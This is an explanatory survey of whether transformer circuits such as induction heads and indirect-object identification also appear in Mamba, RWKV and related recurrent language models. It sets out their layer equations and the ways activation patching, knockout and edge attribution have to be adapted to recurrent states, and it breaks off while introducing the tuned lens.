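# Do circuits found in transformers also appear in Mamba, RWKV and other recurrent language models?

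## How attention and recurrent layers carry information, and which transformer findings are at issue

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the network computes those probabilities. It usually explains them in terms of circuits, small parts of the network that each account for one behaviour, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers found most of the known circuits in transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and of most large language models since. In a transformer, information moves between tokens through attention, which gives each token direct access to every earlier one.

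Recurrent language models cannot look back at earlier tokens directly. Mamba, RWKV, Gated DeltaNet and similar models keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size store that every new token updates, and later tokens can use only what is still in it. Older recurrent networks trained slowly and scaled badly, but the newer ones compete with transformers. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model that averaged 63.3% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 59.1% for Pythia-2.8B, a transformer trained on the same data. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters. The weights of both families are public, and developers now also release hybrid models that mix recurrent layers with some attention layers.

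Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, treat Mamba as a test case for whether findings from transformers also hold for recurrent models, since most interpretability techniques are older than the architecture. The findings might not carry over for two reasons. The methods might fail, because many of them intervene on attention heads and Mamba has none. Or the methods might work but reveal different mechanisms. A circuit made of attention heads can't reappear piece by piece in a model without heads, but the same algorithm could still run on other parts.

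### The residual stream and attention

Transformers and the newer recurrent models both have a residual stream. The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. The residual stream is the running sum at each token position. After the last layer, a matrix turns this sum into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

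*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer writes into some directions of the vector, and any later layer can read those directions. What a layer has written stays there unless another layer writes its negative. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one layer's contribution without changing the rest. Mamba's residual stream works the same way, so the architectures differ in how they move information between positions.

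In a transformer, attention heads do that job. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values at i and all earlier positions:

y_i = Σ_(j≤i) w_ij v_j, with w_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weight on token j is large when its key matches the query at i, and a head "attends" to the tokens on which it puts weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source token (queries and keys) is separable from the choice of what to move (values and the output matrix). That separation is why people can look at an attention pattern and read off where information came from, though not what it was.

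Attention works like a lookup over stored tokens. The model keeps the keys and values of the entire context, so it can wait to match a query against them until it needs the information. Gu and Dao point out that storing the context uncompressed makes attention effective but also inefficient, because the computation for each new token grows with the length of the text.

### The Mamba layer, step by step

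A Mamba layer takes in the residual stream at every position and does the following.

1. **Projection.** Two linear maps produce two wider vectors, each with one number per channel. One goes on to step 2, the other to step 5.
2. **Short convolution.** In each channel, a learned filter mixes the present token's number with those of the three tokens before it. A nonlinearity, SiLU, follows: SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z). Call the result x_t.
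3. **State update.** Each channel has a state h of N numbers, and the layer computes h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t.
4. **Readout.** The channel's output is y_t = C_t h_t, plus a learned multiple of x_t itself.
5. **Output gate.** The layer multiplies y_t, channel by channel, by the SiLU of the second vector from step 1.
6. **Return.** A last linear map brings the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it in.

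Only two of these steps, the short convolution and the state update, move information between tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso rely on this when they look for the layers that move information about names from one token to another.

Mamba also has no separate MLP, the per-token network that follows attention in a transformer. Gu and Dao combined the functions of attention and the MLP in one block, and used two Mamba blocks where a transformer of the same size would have one attention layer and one MLP. Mamba-370m, with 48 layers, is therefore about as deep as a 24-layer transformer, so layer numbers in the two architectures are not directly comparable.

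The subscripts on A, B and C are the important part. In earlier state-space models, the family from which Mamba descends, the three were the same at every token. In Mamba they depend on the input:

Δ_t = softplus(linear function of x_t)

A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

B_t = Δ_t · W_B x_t

C_t = W_C x_t

In the last two lines, x_t is the vector of all the channels. Softplus is log(1 + e^z), which is always positive, and A is a set of learned negative numbers, so every entry of A_t lies between 0 and 1. A_t varies from token to token only through Δ_t, the selection gate. B_t varies through both Δ_t and its own projection, and C_t doesn't involve Δ_t.

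Some numbers make the gate's effect clearer. Take A = −1. With Δ = 0.1 the layer keeps exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the old state. With Δ = 0.7 it keeps half, and with Δ = 3 only 5%. Since B_t also scales with Δ_t, a token with a large gate both wipes more of the past and writes more strongly. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case (N = 1, A = −1, B = 1) the update comes down to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

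with g_t a sigmoid of the input, which is the gate of classical recurrent networks. In the full layer each channel has its own Δ, and each of its N coordinates has its own A, so some parts of the state fade within a few tokens while others last much longer.

This input-dependence improved accuracy on selective copying, a toy task from the same paper where a model has to remember certain tokens scattered at random among filler. The Mamba architecture got 56.4% right with fixed A, B and C, and 99.8% with selection.

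### Linear attention, the delta rule and RWKV

Another family of recurrent layers starts from attention and drops the softmax. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, set out the main variants in one notation. The state is a matrix S, and linear attention updates and reads it like this:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, y_t = S_t q_t

Here, k and q are the key and query after the feature map used in practice. If k has length one, multiplying the matrix v kᵀ by k returns v, so the matrix stores each token's value under its key. Reading with a query q gives the sum of all stored values, each weighted by k_j · q.

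Values stored under overlapping keys interfere with each other. If two keys have length one and k_1 · k_2 = 0.3, reading with k_1 returns v_1 + 0.3 v_2. Because the layer never removes anything from the state, readouts become noisier as it writes more tokens.

DeltaNet deals with this by the delta rule:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. The layer writes only this correction, scaled by a factor β_t between 0 and 1. If β_t = 1 and the key has length one, then S_t k_t = v_t exactly, so the new value has replaced the old one under that key. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, note that the update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between S k_t and v_t. Gated DeltaNet first shrinks the whole of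 S_(t−1) by a factor α_t, also between 0 and 1, so it can fade everything at once as well as overwrite one entry. Mamba can only fade old content, because its gate acts on coordinates of the state regardless of which token filled them.

RWKV has changed so much between versions that a result about "RWKV" needs a version number. Version 4, from 2023, computes in each channel a weighted average of past values:

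wkv_t = [ Σ_(i<t) e^(−(t−1−i)w + k_i) v_i + e^(u + k_t) v_t ] / [ Σ_(i<t) e^(−(t−1−i)w + k_i) + e^(u + k_t) ]

Here w is a decay rate, learned in training and then the same for every token, and u is a separate weight for the current token. The formula contains no query, so a token's weight depends on its own key and its distance from the current token. The current token can adjust what is retrieved only by scaling whole channels up or down afterwards, through an output gate. A model can run this as a recurrence by storing just the two sums, so the state is very small.

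Version 7, from 2025, has a matrix state of 64 by 64 numbers per head and a generalised delta rule:

S_t = S_(t−1) (diag(w_t) − κ_t (a_t ⊙ κ_t)ᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The decay w_t now depends on the input and has one entry per key channel. The key for removal, κ_t, can differ from the key for writing, k_t, and a_t sets how much of each channel to replace. The result is much closer to Gated DeltaNet than to RWKV-4.

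The RWKV versions all use token shift, which blends each token's input with the previous token's before the layer computes keys and the other quantities. Token shift plays a similar role to Mamba's short convolution but reaches back one token instead of three.

### Writing a recurrence as an attention matrix

Recurrent layers don't compute attention weights, but the weights are there implicitly. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, got at them by unrolling the recurrence. Starting from an empty state:

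h_1 = B_1 x_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

Multiplying by C_t gives the output, and in general token j contributes to the output at position i with weight

α_ij = C_i (A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1)) B_j

These weights form the implicit attention matrix. For example, if the state is a single number and B_1 = 1, A_2 = 0.9, A_3 = 0.5 and C_3 = 2, then token 1 has weight 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the output at token 3. If B_2 and B_3 are also 1, token 2 has weight 1 and token 3 has weight 2.

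These weights sum to 3.9. They can have any sum and either sign, whereas softmax weights are never negative and always sum to one. The bigger difference is that a token in between can permanently reduce the weight of an earlier one. If token 2 has a large selection gate, so that A_2 is 0.1, the weight of token 1 at position 3 drops to 0.1, and its weight at every later position shrinks by the same factor. In softmax attention, a token in between can reduce token 1's weight for one query, but the key and value of token 1 remain stored, and a later query can still retrieve them at full strength.

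With a realistic state of N numbers, α_ij is a sum over N terms, each with its own decay. The first and last factors then behave rather like a query and a key: C_i and B_j are both vectors of length N, and the weight is large when they line up on coordinates that haven't faded. That gives Mamba a form of content-based lookup which RWKV-4 lacks within a single layer. It also gives researchers far too many matrices to look at. Ali and colleagues count about three orders of magnitude more than in a transformer, since every channel has its own. (The channels do share B and C up to scale, so the matrices have a common pattern and differ in Δ and A.)

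The delta rule unrolls the same way, with a matrix in place of each decay factor. Each token m between tokens j and i contributes a factor (I − β_m k_m k_mᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. A token with a similar key weakens the old association, and one with an unrelated key leaves it unchanged.

The 2024 matrix covers only steps 3 and 4 of the Mamba layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) extends it to the short convolution, the activation and the output gate, and does the same for RWKV and other recurrent layers. Each extra step becomes one more matrix in a product, and the paper reports that the fuller version explains model outputs better.

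Leaving out the convolution can put the weight in the wrong column. Suppose, in the example above, that the filter in some channel passes on only the previous token. The input to the state at position 2 is then token 1, which reaches position 3 with weight C_3 A_3 B_2 = 1. Wolf and colleagues' version assigns that weight to token 1, but the narrower matrix would assign it to token 2.

Even the full matrix describes only how the layer combined its inputs on one particular text, because its weights, like those in ordinary attention patterns, depend on the input. Replacing token 1 changes x_1, Δ_1 and B_1 and, through the convolution, the gates of the next three tokens. To find out what would have happened on another text, one has to intervene on the model and rerun it.

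### The induction circuit and the IOI circuit

The best-known transformer circuit completes repeated sequences. Given [A][B] … [A], it raises the probability that [B] comes next, whatever A and B are. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" once, the circuit makes it more likely after the next "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in small attention-only transformers in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in 34 transformers of various sizes.

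An induction circuit, which completes the pattern A B … A with B, uses two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B also holds information about A. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to B and copies B to the output. The circuit thus has an association step, which links B to A, and a retrieval step, which looks B up. Tracing the weights by hand is impractical in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads there as heads that, on repeated random tokens, attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

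Olsson and colleagues argued more broadly that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at prediction as it gets further into a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In transformers with more than one layer, it jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, during the same period that induction heads formed. One-layer transformers did not form induction heads or show the jump. The evidence for small models is causal, since removing the heads also removes most of the in-context learning, at least in models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for large models is correlational.

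In one experiment that bears directly on recurrent models, they altered the transformer so that each key was a learned blend of the current token's key and the previous one's. With these "smeared keys", even one-layer models developed in-context learning. The blend already links each token to the one before it, so the model no longer needs a separate previous-token head. RWKV's token shift is nearly the same operation, and Mamba's short convolution can do it too. In principle, then, a single recurrent layer already has the component for which an ordinary transformer needs an extra layer, but whether trained models use it that way has to be tested.

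Recurrent models can do the task too. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on an artificial induction task with texts of 256 tokens, and it still answered perfectly on texts of more than a million. The mechanism is still an open question, but the fixed-size state constrains it. When A appears a second time, an induction head can retrieve B from the stored tokens. A recurrent layer can't go back to B at that point, so it must link B to A when it writes B into the state, before there is any sign that A will return, and in a form that a readout prompted by A can recover.

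The other, more elaborate circuit at issue performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to" with the name that isn't repeated, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which together carry out a three-step procedure.

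- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal, and change the queries of the heads in the next group so that these attend less to "John".
- **Name-mover heads** also act at the last word. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and copy her name to the output.

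Among the remaining heads, previous-token and induction heads provide a second way of detecting the duplicate, while some others make the right answer less likely. Backup name movers do little until someone removes the regular name movers, and then they take over much of their role. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit does the task as well as the full model, leaves nothing out, and contains nothing superfluous. It did much better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest versions of these tests, so people who compare Mamba with this circuit are using an incomplete account of one small model.

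Mamba could follow the same three-step procedure, since none of the steps requires attention. It would detect the repeated name, suppress it and output the other. In the transformer, S-inhibition acts on queries at the end of the sentence, while both names are still available. Mamba could do something similar through C_t, which controls what the last token reads from the state. It could also mark "John" as repeated when it writes the second "John", leaving little to suppress at the end. The two mechanisms are quite different, but both would implement the same algorithm.

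### Activation patching

Activation patching is the main tool for deciding such questions. It replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard three-run form.

In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and saves the internal activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right completion. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. If the output moves back towards "Mary", the patched component carries information that matters for the choice. The researcher then repeats the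 patched run for every component and position of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. For GPT-2 small on IOI it averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. To compare across prompts and models, Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

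A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probabilities for two reasons. It is close to a linear function of the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output, so each component's share is roughly additive. It also cancels out anything that makes names in general more likely. However, a patch that merely damages the model will also lower its confidence in the wrong name, which can look like a partial restoration.

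The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. If two components are both needed, restoring only one has no effect, so denoising misses both and noising finds both. If either is enough, as with name movers and their backups, denoising finds both and noising misses both.

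Finding no sign of a component when patching Mamba is weak evidence that the component is absent, because patching can miss known components even in the model where they were first found. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small one head at a time, using a swapped name as the corruption and the logit difference as the measure, they detected only one of the three name-mover heads in the published circuit.

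Results also depend on how one corrupts the prompt. Some earlier work added random noise to the token vectors instead of swapping in another word. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, factual recall appeared two to five times as concentrated in certain MLP layers with noise as with word swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swaps. The choice of replacement word also determines what the experiment can find. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" traces how the model registers that a name is repeated. Replacing it with "Mary" traces how the model identifies which name is the answer, but would miss a component that only registers the repetition, because its output would be the same on both prompts.

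## Adapting patching and knockout to a recurrent layer

Attention heads are convenient to patch in a transformer, but Mamba has none. A layer of Mamba-370m has 2,048 channels, each with its own small state. Mamba-2, a 2024 revision, groups channels into heads, but each head is a set of channels that share a selection gate. Patching the residual stream works as it does in a transformer. Inside the layer, researchers have to choose among several less familiar places to intervene, and the choice largely determines what a result means.

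### Where to intervene

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used MambaLens, a library that names a model's internal values so that code can read or replace them during a run. Their intervention sites cover most of the layer, and later work adds the selection gate.

- **Layer input.** A patch here replaces what one layer reads from the residual stream at one position. Later layers read the same stream, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso copy the vector first and change only the copy. The result shows whether the layer needs the information at that position, but not whether the convolution, the state or the output gate uses it.
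- **Convolution slice.** A slice is one token's term in the short convolution. Suppose information about a name enters the state one position late. Patching single terms shows whether this layer's convolution moved it or an earlier layer had already done so. In Mamba-370m the weight on the token three back is always zero, so only three slices can have any effect.
- **Input to the state update.** In the original Mamba, Δ_t, B_t and C_t all depend on x_t, so replacing it changes what the token writes, how much old state it erases and how it reads the state. Mamba-2 is different, as the layer equations in *GHOST* (2026) show. It computes all these quantities side by side from the layer input, so a patch to x_t after the convolution changes only the content. The same experiment on the two versions thus tests different things.
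- **Selection gate.** Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, overwrite only Δ_t, in Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They contrast this with patching the token's whole representation, which changes Δ_t, B_t and C_t together. Even the narrow patch can't tell stronger writing from faster forgetting, since Δ_t controls both. To separate them, one would have to put the new value into the formula for A_t or for B_t alone.
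- **Recurrent state.** Replacing h_t swaps everything the layer has kept from token t and all tokens before it. This shows whether the layer holds the relevant information at that point, but not which token supplied it. Every other layer has its own state, which at first still comes from the original text.
- **Single state write.** The term B_t x_t is what one token position adds to the state. Replacing it leaves the older content and its decay alone. Because of the convolution, though, the write at "Mary" also contains something of the words before it, and some of the information about "Mary" may enter with the next write.
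- **Layer output.** This is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Patching it shows at which positions the layer delivers something useful, and setting it to zero removes the layer. Neither separates what came out of the state from what the layer computed from the current token.

In the three-token example from the previous section, the output at token 3 is y_3 = 0.9x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3. With inputs 10, 4 and 1, the state after token 2 is 13 and y_3 is 15. Suppose another prompt has inputs 20, 1 and 1, so its state after token 2 is 19.

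| Intervention | y_3 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | |
| State after token 2 taken from the other prompt | 21 | The contributions of tokens 1 and 2 together |
| Write of token 1 set to zero | 6 | Token 1's contribution at every position |
| Entry α_31 of the implicit attention matrix set to zero | 6 | Token 1's contribution to position 3 only |
| Gate of token 2 raised so that A_2 falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 33.3 | Token 1's share falls from 9 to 5, token 2's rises from 4 to 26.3 |

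(The last row assumes A = −1, so Δ_2 rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the write grows by the same factor, about 6.6.)

The state patch raises the output by 6 because the change from token 1 raises it by 9 and the change from token 2 lowers it by 3. If the two changes had cancelled exactly, the patch would have shown no effect, even though both tokens matter. Removing a write and removing a single link have the same effect at position 3 and differ only in what other tokens can still read.

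### Cutting a single link

Attention knockout in transformers sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero at chosen layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) does the same in Mamba by setting the implicit attention weight α_ij to zero. These weights don't have to sum to one, so the others can stay as they are. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) had earlier blocked information from flowing from a token to all later ones, and suggested that the convolution would make it difficult to block the flow to only some of them.

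The objection has merit because the convolution lets information about token 1 enter the state with the write at position 2, and setting α_31 to zero doesn't remove it. Knocking out a word can therefore miss part of its contribution, and knocking out the next word can wrongly attribute that part to the next word. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the convolution or the gating. They respond to the concern about fine cuts by saying that a straightforward implementation reproduces patterns known from transformers. This is decent evidence for the links that appear important under knockout, but weaker evidence for dismissing the rest.

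Knockout also shows only roughly which layers matter. Endy and colleagues usually block nine consecutive layers at once, because information can pass through neighbouring layers and blocking fewer may show little effect. Nine layers make up 37.5% of their smallest models.

A finer variant knocks out only the third of the channels with the slowest learned decay, or only the third with the fastest, to see which group carries information between two tokens.

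### Measuring links without cutting them

In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) account for the convolution by measuring instead of intervening. They decompose a layer's output at position i into a sum of vectors, one for each source token, and credit each token with its share of every write it enters through the convolution. The length of a token's vector, or a related score, measures how much that token contributed.

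The SiLU function after the convolution makes an exact split impossible because it isn't additive. Two inputs of 1 give SiLU(2) = 1.76 if they are added first, but 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46 if SiLU is applied to each separately. LaTIM applies it separately because this came closer to the real layer than the Taylor expansions that Pitorro and Treviso tried. An exact split requires a model without this SiLU, which means more training. They trained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 this way, and it translated about as well as the original (83.3 against 83.4 on COMET, a measure of translation quality).

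To check the scores, they trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, a task where the right source tokens are known. For Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision at finding these tokens was 0.86, against 0.49 for the implicit attention matrix of Ali and colleagues. For the original Mamba, the gain was small (0.41 against 0.36). On German–English translation, LaTIM's scores for a 130-million-parameter Mamba were much closer to human word alignments than the older matrix was, with an error rate of 0.46 against 0.84, each at its best layer.

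LaTIM keeps the gates and the matrices B and C at the values they took on the given text, so it misses a token that matters only because it changes a gate, such as one that makes the layer erase something. It is good for choosing which links to cut, but it can't replace cutting them.

### Blocking all flow between tokens in a layer

The convolution comes before the state update, so corrupting its input also corrupts the state. A change at one position alters x_t there and at up to three following positions, all of which write to the state that later tokens read. Replacing the convolution's input at every position with values from a corrupted run removes everything specific to the original prompt from both the convolution and the state. The output gate still receives original values, but it acts only within its own position. Replacing only the states would still let information from neighbouring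 tokens reach the output, because x_t already mixes those tokens and the layer adds a multiple of x_t directly to its output.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use this to find layers that have to move information. They start with every layer blocked, unblock the one that raises accuracy most, and repeat until accuracy reaches about 90%. They point out that the block doesn't remove any flow common to both prompts. A blocked layer can also still process tokens that an earlier, unblocked layer has combined at one position.

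The block replaces the convolution's input from the current token as well as from other tokens, so the layer also loses much of its ability to process the current token in place. A layer that moves no information between tokens could therefore still look necessary. The search adds one layer at a time, so it finds a sufficient set of layers, but a smaller one may exist.

### Path patching through states

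An ordinary patch to a recurrent state measures the state's total effect. The changed state alters the layer's output, which alters later layers and what they write into their own states. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses path patching to isolate the part of the effect that doesn't pass through other states. This method inserts one state from the corrupted run into a run on the clean prompt, while holding all other states at their clean values.

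Once they know which layer's state matters, they work backwards, patching the input to that layer's state update at one position after another to find where the information entered. At that position, they patch the convolution's input to learn which tokens the information came from. The prompts are random induction sequences (A B … A), and they run this last step once with a corrupted B and once with a corrupted A to test whether a single write combines both tokens, as induction in one layer would require.

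Holding the other states fixed can hide a layer's effect when its state feeds another layer's, because the second state keeps its clean value. A single layer identified by path patching may therefore be only the last step of a longer chain.

### Edge attribution patching with token positions

To search the whole model, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treat it as a graph in which every layer receives an input from the embedding and from each earlier layer. With 48 layers this makes 1,225 connections, or edges, including those to the final output. The residual stream is a sum, so one can corrupt a single edge, from layer i to layer j, like this:

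patched input_j = input_j − output_i + corrupted output_i

Layer j then receives the corrupted version of layer i's output, while every other layer still receives the clean one. Testing every edge this way takes one run per edge. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from gradients:

score(i → j) = (corrupted output_i − output_i) · ∂m/∂input_j

Here m is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. The score is how much m would change if it were a linear function of layer j's input.

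The gradient estimate is inaccurate where m is strongly curved. Suppose m = u², and corruption moves u from 0 to 1. The true change is 1, but the estimate is 0 using the gradient at the start and 2 using the gradient at the end. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient over intermediate points. At u = 0, 0.5 and 1, the gradients are 0, 1 and 2, which average to 1, the true change. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mix in the corruption on all edges in equal steps, and say that 5 to 10 steps are usually enough.

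The standard method adds up each edge's scores over all token positions. The positional version keeps a separate score for each position, which gives 24,500 scores for a 20-token prompt. An edge may help at one name and hurt at another, and a sum would hide both effects. The positional version requires prompts that line up token by token, so that position 5, for example, is always the second name.

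To get a circuit, they rank the edges by score and use binary search to find the smallest number of top edges that keeps accuracy at a chosen level, such as 85%, when all other edges are corrupted. This circuit is the smallest only for that ranking. A different set of edges might be smaller if two edges matter only in combination or if one can replace the other.

Every edge connects two layers at the same token position, but information moves between tokens inside a layer. The graph therefore shows this movement only indirectly, when a layer depends on a name at one position and its output matters at another. Finding out how the name moved requires examining the slices, states and writes inside that layer.

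### Getting at the state in practice

Mamba's fast implementation runs the whole recurrence in one fused GPU kernel. The kernel keeps the intermediate states h_t in on-chip memory and returns only the outputs, so an outside program cannot read or replace the states. Patching them requires a slower version that computes the recurrence token by token. MambaLens provides a separate hook for the state at each token. More general tools such as pyvene intervene on the inputs and outputs of a network's modules, so they can reach the state only if the model's code exposes it as one of these.

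During text generation, the code usually stores only the latest state and overwrites it at each token, so a saved reference to the state will later point to different numbers. The researcher has to copy the values instead. The state is the same size after 10 tokens as after 1,000, which makes it easier to move between prompts of different lengths than a transformer's state.

### What patching can establish

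One patch may replace several correlated variables at once, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, lists among the main risks of patching. This normally happens when researchers patch a recurrent state. They can reduce the problem by choosing prompts that differ in a single word, or by patching writes to the state instead of the state itself.

Interactions between components are harder to deal with. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect depends partly on what other components are doing. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, this caused patching to miss some components and exaggerate the importance of others.

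In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out which interactions an experiment can miss if it patches one site at a time. Suppose site A feeds site B, both values are 0 in the clean run, and B normally copies A, so b = a. Suppose also that the output contains the term a(b − a). Patching only A changes both values equally, so b − a stays 0. Patching only B leaves a at 0. The term is zero in both cases, so an experiment can reveal it only by patching both sites, for example to a = 1 and b = 3, which makes it 2.

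How much single-site patching misses depends on how the sites are connected. When one site is a linear function of another (plus a constant), it misses 30% of the dimensions in the class of cubic interactions, and with five such sites it misses 71.4%. For idealised softmax and gated linear-attention connections, it can in principle detect every polynomial interaction. Recurrent layers have connections of both kinds. Within a layer, each state is a linear function of the previous one, because the gates depend on the layer's input and not on its state. Patches to states at different tokens should therefore fall under the linear case, whereas a patch to the layer input also changes the gates.

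That is an inference from the theory, and the experiments don't settle it. Kadu and colleagues ran 185 tests in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, patching both sites made the kind of interaction that single-site patching tends to miss more than ten times as visible, in mean square. Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, but the paper describes the patched sites only as attention-block outputs, so it doesn't clearly test a recurrent layer.

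They also propose a direct check, which compares the effect of patching B when A is clean with its effect when A has changed:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Here, "only A changed" means the experimenter holds B at its clean value. If T is zero, B's effect carries over. The check covered only the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers in GPT-2 small. In a typical run, T was 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, so the effect carried over well, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17%.

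We have less reason to expect this of gates and stored content in a recurrent layer, because the layer multiplies them. In the three-token example, changing x_1 from 10 to 20 raises y_3 by 9 when A_2 is 0.9, but only by 1 when A_2 is 0.1. T is then −8, almost as large in magnitude as the original effect. A token's measured effect in one sentence may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in another sentence where a later token has a large gate.

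Patching only part of an activation can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, consider a patch along a single direction in the activation space. Suppose the first coordinate differs between two prompts but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is 0 on both prompts. The activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Patching from the first prompt into the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the second prompt's activation to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the diagonal direction to encode the difference between the prompts.

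Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this illusion in transformers, for IOI and factual recall. It arises easily in MLP layers because their output matrix maps many directions to zero. They didn't test recurrent models, but Mamba's output projection has the same property. In Mamba-370m it maps 2,048 channels to a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, so it must map at least 1,024 independent directions to zero.

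This illusion is relevant to work such as *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which copies selected activation dimensions between runs of a Mamba model. It reports a causal effect of 0.65 for dimensions chosen with sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features) and 0.48 for dimensions chosen with probes. These results show that the patch can change the output, but showing that the model itself uses those dimensions also requires evidence that they vary with the input in normal runs and that later layers use that variation. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

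## Lenses, steering vectors and truth probes in Mamba and RWKV

Some interpretability tools can be used on recurrent layers without being redesigned. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test of transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They chose methods that work on whole activation vectors and so don't depend on attention heads. The tuned lens extracts a provisional prediction from a middle layer, steering vectors shift the model's behaviour, and probes test whether a model that gives the wrong answer still represents the right one internally.

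| Experiment | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | Mamba 790M, 1.4B and 2.8B; RWKV-4 3B | Pythia |
| Steering | Mamba 2.8B; RWKV-5 7B | BTLM 3B; Llama 2 7B |
| Probes | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B |

RWKV-5 replaces the vector-valued state of RWKV-4 with a matrix-valued one. Mamba 2.8B and BTLM are the most closely matched models to compare because they are about the same size, were pretrained on the same data (SlimPajama), and received the same chat fine-tuning for the steering experiment.

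### Reading predictions from the residual stream

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ, skips all the remaining layers and applies the model's last two operations:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. This works if the middle layers represent words with the same directions as the last layer, but they often don't. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network.

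Their tuned lens corrects for this with a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

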